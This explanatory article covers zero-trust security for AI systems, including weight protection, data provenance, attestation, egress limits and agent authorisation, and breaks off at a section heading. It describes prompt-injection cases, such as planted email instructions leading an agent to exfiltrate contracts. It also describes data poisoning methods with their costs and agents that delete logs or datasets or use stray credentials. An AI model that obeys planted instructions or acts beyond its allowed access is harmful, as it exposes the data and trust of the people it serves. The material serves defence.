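# Zero Trust for AI Systems and Automated Breach Detection and Containment

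## Zero trust, the parts of an AI system, and the clocks that measure a breach

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that grants access by checking each request, never by network location. A laptop at headquarters is trusted no more than one in a hotel lobby. Security engineers developed the idea for corporate networks, to protect email, payroll and source code. Organisations that build or run AI can apply it to training data, models and AI agents (systems that use a language model to choose and carry out actions through software tools).

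Access checks do not keep every intruder out, so organisations also need to detect breaches and stop them. The security operations center (SOC) is the team that does this by watching an organisation's systems, investigating alerts and responding to intrusions. SOCs have begun to use automation and AI for parts of this work. Roughly speaking, access checks limit how much an intruder can reach, and detection and containment also limit the time available to reach it.

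### The perimeter and its weakness

For a long time companies put their defences at the edge of the network. A firewall kept strangers out by filtering traffic between the internal network and the internet, and the applications inside trusted whatever reached them. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) makes the usual comparison to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate, where anyone who gets through the gate can move freely inside.

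Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment and an attacker takes over the employee's laptop. Because the laptop is inside the network perimeter, file servers, databases and administrators' consoles accept its connections as internal traffic, and the attacker can try one after another until one gives access to something valuable. The firewall at the perimeter is little help, since this traffic never crosses it. Security people call this spread from system to system lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes lateral movement behind a breached perimeter as "unhindered" and ranks it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. The document, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and often cited as SP 800-207, is the standard reference on zero trust.

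The network perimeter was also getting harder to find. Employees worked from home and on their own phones, and companies moved applications to rented cloud servers, so a good part of what the perimeter had protected was now outside it.

The idea behind zero trust is older than the term. According to Rose and colleagues, the US Defense Department and its information systems agency published a strategy called "black core", which shifted attention from the perimeter to the security of individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised "de-perimeterization", the case against trusting a connection because of where it comes from. John Kindervag later coined "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester. Google began redesigning its internal security in response to Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009, according to *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*.

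BeyondCorp, the design that came out of that work, removes the privileged internal network. Google put its corporate applications on the public internet behind a gateway that checks access. In its own buildings, it connects staff laptops to an "unprivileged" network that closely resembles an outside one. Access depends on the device and the user, so an engineer in a coffee shop goes through the same checks as one in the office.

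### What NIST means by zero trust

NIST's definition describes a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender already assumes an attacker has compromised. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its present task needs. Rose and colleagues spell the definition out in seven tenets, which they present as an ideal that few organisations will meet in pure form:

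1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication gets the same protection, inside the building or out.
3. Access lasts for one session, and access to one resource brings no access to another.
4. A changing policy decides, taking account of the user, the program, the state of the device and circumstances such as time or reported attacks.
5. The organisation monitors the security of every device and trusts none by default.
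6. Authentication (who is this?) and authorisation (may they do this?) come before access, and can recur during a session.
7. The organisation collects what it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve the policy.

The third tenet is less strict than the slogan. NIST allows a requester to have been checked "sometime recently", whereas BeyondCorp repeats its authorisation check on every request. Two products can therefore both be called zero trust but differ in how often they check a requester.

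NIST also uses the term "implicit trust zone" for an area where everyone is trusted because they passed the same check. Its example is an airport boarding area, which passengers enter through one security checkpoint. The older model wrongly treated a whole corporate network behind a firewall as one such zone. Zero trust moves the checks as close as possible to each resource, so that passing one grants access only to that resource. Segmentation serves the same purpose by dividing systems into small zones, so that an intruder in one cannot freely reach the others.

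### One request, step by step

Ward and Beyer give the example of an engineer who wants to open Google's internal code-review application. Before the engineer makes the request, Google has already listed every company-managed device in an inventory and given each one a certificate that ties it to its inventory record. Google also keeps a user database in sync with the personnel system, so people's access changes when they change jobs or leave the company.

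The engineer opens the application from a company laptop on airport wifi. The request goes to the access proxy, the gateway in front of all the corporate applications, and the laptop presents its certificate. The proxy has no record of a login, so it redirects the engineer to a sign-on page. The engineer supplies a main credential and a second factor, receives a short-lived token, and returns to the proxy. The Access Control Engine then runs four checks. The user must belong to the engineering group, the device must be a managed device in good standing, and each must have a high enough trust level. The proxy forwards the request to the application if all four checks pass and refuses it otherwise.

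Trust levels change. A laptop that has missed a recent operating-system update may drop to a lower level, and because the engine repeats the checks on every request, the laptop can lose access during a session.

In NIST's terms, the Access Control Engine is a policy decision point, the component that decides whether to allow a request. The access proxy is a policy enforcement point, the component in the request's path that carries out the decision. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which acts on it. The administrator issues any credential the session needs and instructs the enforcement point to open or close the connection. These instructions travel on a separate channel from the application's data.

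The policy engine makes its decision using what NIST calls a trust algorithm, which weighs five kinds of input: the request, records about the user or program making it, the known and observed state of the device, the minimum requirements set by the resource's owners, and outside intelligence about current attacks. NIST does not prescribe the weights, which an organisation may set itself or a vendor may keep proprietary. Much of a zero-trust system's quality therefore depends on choices that the architecture diagram does not show.

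Organisations move to zero trust gradually. Google ran a traffic monitor on staff devices to simulate the new network. Users became candidates for the move if that network would have allowed more than 99.9% of their traffic over 30 days. The monitor began blocking forbidden traffic only for users above 99.99%, and Google treated another 30 days of successful blocking as strong evidence that the device was ready. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defence while they modernise.

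### What a passed check does not prove

Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with a real human resources employee's credentials and company laptop may still be able to open the employee database. Zero trust should prevent the attacker from going on from that database to reach everything else. It may also help with detection, since a trust algorithm that uses past behaviour can spot and refuse access outside an account's normal pattern. The decision point itself becomes a target, because an administrator who can edit its rules can open almost anything, and legitimate work can stop if the decision point goes offline.

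Rose and colleagues also warned in 2020 that organisations were starting to use software agents to manage security, and that an attacker who could interact with such an agent might trick it into doing something the attacker had no right to do. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call the general form of this problem the hijacked authorised agent. The agent passes identity checks because its identity is real, and it has permission for everything it touches, but its instructions now come from someone else. Google has moved on from the 2014 design for related reasons. Valente and Zalewski (2026), in *Beyond Zero*, write that the design's assumptions of human users, human speed and whole applications as the unit of trust no longer suffice.

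### What an attacker can reach in an AI system

An AI system continually takes in data and transforms it, which gives an attacker more places to intervene than a corporate database, where data mostly stays in place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a loop in which data passes through a model and an agent to become an action, and the action produces new data. Harm can follow the same path, so a poisoned document can lead to a harmful action. Eight parts of the system matter when deciding where to put checks.

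| Part | What it is | What an attacker can do there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The text, images and records from which a model learns | Poisoning: plant examples that teach the model errors or hidden behaviour |
| Code and dependencies | Training programs and the outside software packages they import | Tampering: slip malicious code in through a package |
| Training cluster | The networked machines that run the training | Tampering with a run; theft of data or of partly trained models |
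| Model registry | The store of finished model versions awaiting use | Tampering: swap an approved model for an altered one |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | Theft: whoever copies them has the model |
| Inference service | The servers that run the model and return its answers | Data leakage, including training data drawn out through repeated queries |
| Retrieval store | Documents the system looks up and adds to the model's input | Prompt injection through a planted document; leakage of files to users with no right to them |
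| Agent tools | The email accounts, databases and programs an agent can operate | Prompt injection that ends in a real action; tampering with the tool itself |

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material an AI reads, and the AI follows them. It works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell them apart. Li and colleagues give examples from shared scientific computing clusters. An attacker can hide instructions in the header of an astronomy data file, leave them in a temporary folder that another user's agent will read, or compromise a tool so that its ordinary output carries them. The hijacked agent can then send out sensitive data inside its normal encrypted traffic to the company that hosts its language model, which the cluster has to allow for the agent to work.

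Zero trust fits some of these harms better than others. Theft of weights is close to the problem its designers had in mind, since an enforcement point can refuse someone who requests a valuable file without a good reason. Poisoning is harder to stop. Checks can restrict who writes to a training dataset, but they won't stop an authorised training job from reading a file that is already poisoned. Prompt injection presents the same problem, and is harder still because much of what an agent reads, such as web pages and incoming email, comes from people the organisation cannot vet.

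Little is known about how often each kind of attack happens. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), a yearly study for which the Ponemon Institute interviewed people at 600 breached organisations, found that 13% had suffered a breach involving an AI model or application. Of those, 30% reported a supply chain compromise, such as a tampered app or plug-in, 24% model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs), 21% evasion (inputs crafted to make the model misbehave), 17% prompt injection and 15% data poisoning. Respondents could name more than one of these five categories, none of which covers stolen weights. The percentages for each category are based on only about 78 organisations (13% of 600), and IBM warns that its sample does not support margins of error. The figure for model inversion is especially doubtful, since such an attack can look to the victim like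 a lot of ordinary queries.

### One breach, four clocks

People use the same few terms for quite different periods when they measure how long a breach lasts. This timeline shows those periods in a single breach. The totals, 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it, come from SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a news article on IBM's latest survey. The dates of the first alert and the analyst's work are invented for illustration, and the drawing is not to scale.

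```
Entry           First alert     Analyst opens   Confirmation    Containment     Recovery
Day 0           Day 120         Day 182.5       Day 183         Day 247         later
|---------------|---------------|---------------|---------------|---------------|
|<--------------------------------------------->|  dwell time; time to identify
                                |<------------->|  time to resolution
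time to contain ................................|<------------->|

```

Dwell time is the time from an intruder's entry to detection, while time to identify is the time from a breach's start to its discovery. The two are the same in an intrusion like this one, but time to identify also applies to breaches that have no intruder. In IBM's 2025 sample, human error was the root cause of 26% of breaches and IT failure of another 23%.

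The choice of when to count a breach as detected is partly a matter of convention. The timeline uses confirmation, when somebody at the organisation knows there is a breach, because nobody learns of a breach from an alert they haven't read. A team that counted the first alert as detection would report 120 days for the same breach instead of 183. Sometimes there is no internal alert. In IBM's 2025 study, organisations' own security teams and tools found only half of the breaches. Outsiders such as researchers or the police found 31%, and the attacker disclosed the remaining 19%.

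Time to contain runs from discovery until the organisation has stopped the breach from spreading. IBM adds it to time to identify and calls the sum the breach lifecycle, here 247 days. IBM treats recovery separately. It covers restoring operations, paying fines, regaining customer confidence and adding new safeguards, and it can continue long after containment. Only 35% of the organisations in the 2025 study had fully recovered, and of those, 76% had needed more than 100 days. *Reducing the Cost of a Data Breach*, from the security vendor CyberMaxx, instead counts time to contain until service is restored, so its measure ends during what IBM calls recovery.

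Time to resolution comes from the daily work of the SOC. Monitoring software gathers logs, raises alerts when something matches a rule or looks statistically unusual, and groups related alerts into an "incident" for a person to investigate. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) measures the time from an analyst first opening an incident to its being marked resolved. Many of these incidents are not breaches. Analysts close some as false positives, and *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), based on over a year of fieldwork inside a SOC, reports that most tickets there concern low-interest events that merit no further investigation. Average time to resolution therefore mostly measures how fast a team gets through routine work. The clock also stops whenever the analyst closes the incident, even if the analyst has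 mistaken a real breach for a false positive and the intruder is still inside.

The main analysis by Bono and colleagues includes only incidents that analysts resolved within 12 hours of opening them, so if AI halved the time to resolution, it would save at most 6 hours per incident. Suppose an analyst opens the incident at noon on day 182 and takes the full 12 hours to confirm the breach, hand it to a response team and mark the incident resolved. If AI cuts this to 6 hours and nothing else changes, containment comes 6 hours sooner and the breach lasts 246.75 days instead of 247, a reduction of 0.1%. If the investigation had required ten such incidents, one after another, the saving would be two and a half days, and it would take 99 of them to shorten the breach by a tenth.

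Faster analysts could still shorten a breach by getting to the next incident sooner. In the timeline, the first alert waited more than 62 days to be opened. Long waits are plausible, since Bono and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved. The time saved on routine tickets might let an analyst open this alert on day 121. If the analyst still worked on it for 12 hours and the response team still needed 64 days, the breach would end halfway through day 185. It would be a quarter shorter, but the incident's time to resolution would still be 12 hours.

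## How model weights, training data and build pipelines are protected

An intruder who stays unnoticed for months has time to copy a model, alter it, or plant bad examples in the data that will train the next one. Zero-trust designs for AI put a check at each point where this could happen, from data intake to the server that handles user requests. How strict the checks need to be depends on the attacker.

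### RAND's security levels

The usual scale of attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each would probably stop. Each level adds controls to those of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Zero-trust grade | Some controls on weights that start here |
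| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Traditional | Access control and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Initial | Storage on servers only, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Advanced | Approval by several people; interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Optimal | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
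| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Optimal | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The grades in the third column come from a maturity model by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). An organisation can earn the top grade and still fall well short of SL4, because zero trust is only one of dozens of listed measures. SL4 also requires guards, specialised hardware and vetted staff.

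Parts of RAND's 2024 report, which judged SL5 impossible to achieve, are now out of date. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit working with AI companies, published a first draft of what achieving it would take. In that draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with several years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

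RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

### Checking data before a model learns from it

Most checks on data use two cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one character of the file changes. A digital signature ties that fingerprint to whoever holds a particular secret key. Together they provide a record of where the data came from and who has changed it since, known as its provenance.

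The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in the US, UK and New Zealand, including the US National Security Agency and the FBI, recommend that suppliers sign their original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. The organisation using the data keeps these records in an append-only ledger, which nobody can rewrite unnoticed. Each time a training run opens the database, software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database.

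Hashes work well against an attack called split-view poisoning. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the images stay on other people's sites. When the owner of a site lets its domain lapse, an attacker can buy the domain and put different images at the same addresses. According to the allied guidance, an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset to poison it effectively for roughly $1,000, and poisoning COYO-700M can cost as little as $60. If the curator published a hash of every image when compiling the list, anyone who downloads the images later can discard those that no longer match.

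Hashes don't protect against frontrunning, in which an attacker alters the data before anyone computes the hash. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit pages shortly before a snapshot, so that it captures the edits before volunteers can undo them. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The snapshot's hash and any signature on it would still be valid. Wikipedia could make the attack harder by taking snapshots at random times or over a longer period.

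This is a general limit of provenance. A signature shows who supplied the data and that nobody has altered it since, but the supplier may have signed something that was already bad. Campbell's *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a reference architecture for defence and government users, runs into the same limit with a measure called the Dataset Authenticity Index. The organisation splits a dataset into n segments and compares each with its signed hash:

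DAI = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) / n

Here V is 1 for a segment that matches and 0 for one that does not. A dataset that was poisoned before it arrived and has not changed since therefore scores 1.0. The index is also not sensitive enough to small changes. Campbell proposes an investigation "proportional to the deviation" from 1.0, so 100 altered segments in a million would give 0.9999 and prompt very little investigation. Yet Campbell also cites research in which a relatively small number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor. The allied agencies' rule, to stop the run when the check fails, is safer.

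Rehashing a very large dataset after every change would be slow. Campbell suggests a Merkle tree, in which the computer hashes each segment, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one root hash remains. In a tree of a million segments, updating one means recomputing about 20 hashes.

Quarantine is meant to catch harmful data that provenance checks miss. Thiergart and colleagues propose that all outside data first enter a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Automated screening looks for poisoning, hidden instructions and other adversarial content, and only data that passes may move on. People review what the software flags, or at least a sample of it. The rule covers code, images, audio and test questions as well as training text, since a model might process any of them.

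Screening is the weak part. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and they list the problem among their open questions. They recommend keeping the staging area anyway and funding research into detection. The staging area is useful because it guarantees that everything is screened, but the screening may still pass a carefully poisoned file.

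### Identities for training jobs, and signatures for code

A training job is a program, so it can't type a password or touch a security key. Engineers have often given such programs a long-lived password in a configuration file, but anyone who copies the password can use it. Workload identity replaces the password with a short-lived, cryptographically verifiable identity issued to a running program. Campbell recommends SPIFFE, an open standard for these identities.

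Suppose a job needs a licensed collection of medical images. An identity service first confirms which machine the job is running on and which approved software it consists of, then gives it a certificate that expires within, say, an hour. The job presents the certificate to the image store, where an enforcement point checks that the policy allows the job to read that collection. It refuses requests to read any other collection or to write. A stolen certificate soon expires, but an intruder who controls the job while it runs can access everything the job is allowed to access.

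The training code needs similar protection, because malicious code in an approved job inherits the job's access. In a careful pipeline, a programmer typically signs each change and someone else reviews it. A build service then assembles the program and signs a statement identifying the source code it used and the program it produced. At deployment, an enforcement point refuses any program without a matching statement. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a common framework for such statements.

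Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic requires signed changes in the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure, asks for extra reviews of some changes, and verifies signatures in its build pipeline using SLSA. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time but gives attackers a new target. Thiergart and colleagues warn of inputs written to deceive AI code reviewers.

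At SL4, RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving changes to the code that handles weights, so that an attacker who has taken over two employees' laptops cannot propose and approve a change overnight. RAND also cautions that although the SLSA framework helps to establish how a program was built, the source code may be malicious to begin with, and a compliant program can depend on packages that are not compliant.

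### Signing the finished model

When training ends, the pipeline hashes the model file and signs the hash. Campbell recommends keeping the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without revealing its key, and checking the signature every time a server loads the model. A check only at the first deployment would miss any later replacement of the file.

Campbell describes a signed bill of materials for each model, which lists the model's version and hash, the software it depends on and the key used to sign it, and links to the provenance of its training data. If researchers later find a flaw in a package or poisoned data in a dataset, the organisation can look up which models it affects. Campbell concedes that the main machine-learning frameworks do not yet produce these inventories automatically.

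Python's pickle format, for years the ordinary way to save a PyTorch model, can contain instructions that run when a program opens the file, so loading an untrusted model can run malicious code. Signing a pickle file does not make it harmless, since the signer may not know what is inside. The newer safetensors format avoids this risk by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of them, but it does not prevent backdoors hidden in the weights themselves.

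### Who can touch the weights

RAND's SL3 controls rely on the fact that many people need to use a model's weights but very few need to copy them. Public users send text and get text back. A researcher who wants to fine-tune the model can send it training signals and receive results without reading the weights. Someone who must run arbitrary code on the weights can use either a server that limits how much data can come out or a sealed room with no network connection and no electronic devices going in or out. RAND suggests giving no more than 100 people access to the limited server, 50 access to the sealed room and 20 the ability to copy the weights.

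These interfaces are hard to design. In RAND's example, even a function that returns a single weight by its position exposes the whole model if someone calls it enough times. Popular software for debugging and interpretability research also fails RAND's test because it gives full access to the weights.

In the remaining cases, an Anthropic employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This two-person authorisation means that one stolen account is not enough to gain access. However, the company does not present it as protection against every insider. Its standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who already have access to the systems that process weights or can request it. The two-person rule applies to these same people.

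RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is in the low tens, and others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Practice may be looser than either side would like. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail RAND's SL2.

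Segmentation puts the same limits on machines. Campbell separates training, testing and production, with an explicit policy for anything that crosses between them. Thiergart and colleagues go much further, with a network that has no outside connection. Inside it, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and running only software that engineers have tested and signed. Nobody may write code interactively there. Research experiments that an AI model designs and runs itself take place outside the enclave, so that code that has not passed full human review can't reach the weights.

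### Attestation and confidential computing

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a server normally has to decrypt them to use them. Anyone who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep a program's memory encrypted and inaccessible to the rest of the machine and its administrators. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment.

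Before the organisation releases the key to the weights, it needs proof that the program requesting it is the approved one and is running in such an environment. Hardware provides this proof through attestation, which is signed evidence of what software a machine is running. A typical sequence goes as follows.

1. **Measurement.** As the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and folds the result into a running value: new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece), where H is the hash function. Software can add to this value but cannot reset it, so a change to any piece produces a different final value.
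2. **Challenge.** The program asks for the key. A verifier on another machine answers with a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs the measurement and the nonce with a private key that never leaves the hardware. It also signs a new public key that the program has just created.
4. **Verification.** The verifier checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate for the chip and the nonce, then compares the measurement with a list of approved values. The fresh nonce prevents an attacker from replaying a report that the machine made before the attacker altered it.
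5. **Release.** If everything matches, a key service encrypts the weights' key with the program's new public key, so that only that program can open it.
6. **Use.** The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

In NIST's terms, the verifier is the policy decision point and the key service is the enforcement point. Because the key service can unlock every copy of the model, it is a valuable target. RAND's SL4 avoids this by requiring the protected environment to generate the key itself and never release it. The environment must also run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers.

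Large models run on AI accelerators, specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic, so the protection must cover them too. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to attest independently, encrypt its links to other accelerators and shut out the host computer even when an attacker controls it. Current products fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a trusted environment in the server's main processor. Attestation also covers which programs run, but not everything they might do in combination. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might steal data by chaining individually permitted operations.

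In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack on trusted environments in current server processors. An attacker with physical access to the machine and control of its operating system observes the traffic between processor and memory. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's accelerators, because that attestation relies on the processor's trusted environment. In the sequence above, if an attacker can forge a chip's signature, the verifier will approve a machine that offers no protection, and the key service will send it the key.

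AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for such attacks because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. The security writer Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that these enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access.

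How much the physical attack matters depends on who controls the building the server is in. A company that runs its own guarded data centre can treat the attack as one more step for an intruder who has got past the guards, and confidential computing still protects it against a remote attacker who takes over the operating system. A company that rents servers has a bigger problem, because it may have bought confidential computing to avoid having to trust the provider's staff. In 2024, RAND included protection against physical attack in its SL4 requirements and noted that accelerators did not provide it. Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection on the chips, such as circuits that erase secrets when someone interferes, but warn that such hardware features take years to develop.

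### How fast a model can leave

If the other controls fail and someone is copying the weights, their size still helps the defender, because large files take a long time to copy over a slow connection. Egress control limits what data may leave a zone, where it may go and how fast. The time to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A one-terabyte model, which is 8 trillion bits, takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second and a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second.

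A thief may not need the full terabyte of a model's weights. RAND notes that models still work decently when each weight is reduced to 4 bits, which would shrink a model stored at 16 bits per weight to a quarter of its size. Part of a model may also be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises planning as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
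| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 5% of a terabyte per year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND's example for one SL3 server) | 285 years | 29 years |

A bandwidth cap helps only if someone detects and stops the transfer before it finishes. At 10 megabits per second, a team that takes a full day to do so loses 108 gigabytes, more than RAND's cautious estimate of what matters. IBM's latest survey puts the time to identify a breach at 183 days. The cap would have to be about 0.5 megabits per second to keep a terabyte from leaving in that time, and about 0.05 for 100 gigabytes. An AI company presumably watches its weights more closely than the average firm in that survey watches its files. But an alarm for unusual traffic won't catch a thief who stays within the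 usual volume, so the cap has to be low enough to cover that case too.

In 2025, Anthropic described its egress limits as preliminary. It expected to eventually set rates low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal weights before being detected. It also reported that setting the limits required its engineers to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved detection.

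The report describes a "heated debate" among RAND's experts about the idea. Some thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Five per cent of a terabyte per year is about 1,600 bytes per second, or roughly 350 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) of uncompressed text per second. That is enough for a handful of simultaneous conversations, and RAND would apply the cap to a whole protected site, which may be a data centre. Compression would help somewhat, but a popular chatbot still could not run under the cap.

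RAND's example limits for researchers are hard to reconcile. It suggests keeping a server's total output below 1% of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a terabyte of weights. It also suggests a quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month, which allows each researcher 12 gigabytes a year. Fifty researchers using their full quotas could remove 100 gigabytes in two months.

The limits suit internal research better. Thiergart and colleagues plan for a company whose most valuable models work mainly on its own AI research, and they suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. They would enforce the cap in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. A serious drawback is that training one model across several sites needs a great deal of traffic between them. Under their rules, anything above the cap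 would have to travel on encrypted disks, and they are unsure whether such training would still be possible. They also acknowledge that the method assumes weights are much larger than anything that legitimately needs to leave, so it would stop working if small models became dangerous.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A customer with a valid account can steal some of a model's abilities by sending it many questions and training another model to imitate the answers. This method, called distillation, doesn't require access to the weights, and the enforcement point is supposed to allow every request.

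RAND's main defences are to limit how fast each account can collect answers and to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, since an attacker can spread queries over many of them. At SL4 it adds small random changes to the outputs, which should have little effect on ordinary users. A rate limit alone is a weak barrier, because at 100 tokens per second, a speed RAND mentions, one account could collect about 260 million tokens in a month. RAND considers these kinds of defences less reliable than most of its other measures.

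Staff can also take knowledge out of an organisation without copying any files. A later RAND report extends the five levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how behind a model. These are spread across code, documents, conversations and staff, so they can't be protected by restricting access to a single large file.

### What the documents prescribe, and their evidence

The main design documents share many recommendations, including strong identity, least privilege, signed artefacts and constant monitoring, but differ more in purpose. RAND's guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* sorts controls by phase (design, development, deployment and operation) and deliberately repeats many of them, because a gap in one phase can undo the protection in others. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, which announced its Zero Trust for AI programme in 2026, applies three principles to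 models and agents: verify explicitly, apply least privilege and assume breach. It comes with a reference architecture and a planning workshop that covers 700 controls, and Microsoft planned to add an automated assessment for AI in summer 2026. Campbell's architecture has four layers, for data, the model supply chain, the pipeline and inference, and specifies the audit record each should produce.

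| Document | What it offers | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, security levels | Controls matched to attackers | Interviews, literature and real attacks; averaged expert scores for feasibility |
| RAND, lifecycle guide | Controls ranked within each phase | A weighted sum of catalogued threats |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Rules for signing, tracking and storing data | Established cryptography; research on what poisoning costs |
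| Microsoft | Principles, a workshop and an architecture | Industry standards and its own and customers' experience |
| Campbell | Enforcement points and audit records | Worked scenarios |
| Thiergart and colleagues | A draft standard for SL5 | Workshops with security specialists |
| Anthropic | An account of controls in use | Outside audits and simulated attacks |

None of these documents measures how many thefts or poisonings its design prevents. Campbell acknowledges this, calling the work conceptual and its figures for delay "planning assumptions". A high score in an assessment based on such a document shows that an organisation has the recommended controls, but not that they stop attackers.

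Screening for poisoned data has the weakest evidence of these controls. Hashes and signatures rely on cryptography that specialists have tried to break for decades, and anyone can check the transfer times with a calculator. Two-person approval has a long record in other high-security work, but its value to an AI company depends on how carefully the second person checks.

Anthropic's account is the closest of these to evidence from practice because it describes controls the company has put into operation. By May 2025 Anthropic had introduced more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs. Outside auditors had reviewed an early version of the design and suggested important improvements. The company said it aimed to protect against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 covers. It explicitly excluded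 states that target it specifically. Its list of remaining work began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls".

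## How AI agents are authorised action by action

The limits on who can copy model weights work because engineers can list in advance what each program needs. A training job reads certain data and writes a model, so an enforcement point can refuse everything else. Engineers can't do this for an AI agent, because it chooses its actions as it works. If a sales manager asks an agent to arrange a contract renewal, nobody knows beforehand whether it will need to send two emails or search four years of files.

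### Why a valid identity is not enough

Suppose the manager asks the agent to summarise the morning's email. One message from an attacker contains hidden instructions to send the company's contracts to an outside address, and the agent follows them. This is the hijacked authorised agent that Li and colleagues describe. Every identity check passes, and the manager has permission to read the contracts and to send email.

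The agent only needed to read the inbox, but it could also open the contracts and send email because it was running under the manager's account. Security engineers call this ambient authority, which is the access a program gets from the account it runs under, regardless of its task. Valente and Zalewski list it among the new openings that agents give attackers, and add that the human's own permissions are often already too broad.

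The opposite problem arises when an agent has more access than the person instructing it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK give an example in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company gives an agent broad write access to its devices so that the agent can install security updates. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that the insider could not have deleted directly. A program misused in this way is usually called a confused deputy.

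Agents can also go beyond their task when no attacker is involved. Fisher and Galluzzo (2026) warn in NIST's *Back to the Future* that an agent with broad access may delete whole datasets or codebases while pursuing a vague instruction. Even an agent with narrow access may find a forgotten credential and use it. Tightening agents' permissions therefore leaves a risk if passwords remain in configuration files.

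These cases suggest a rule for what an agent may do during a task:

allowed actions = (agent's permissions) ∩ (user's permissions) ∩ (what the task needs)

The symbol ∩ means the overlap, so an action must be in all three sets. Including the user's permissions protects the firewall logs from the insider, and including the task's needs protects the contracts from the email. Those needs are the hardest part to write down. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but they leave the question open.

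### An identity of its own

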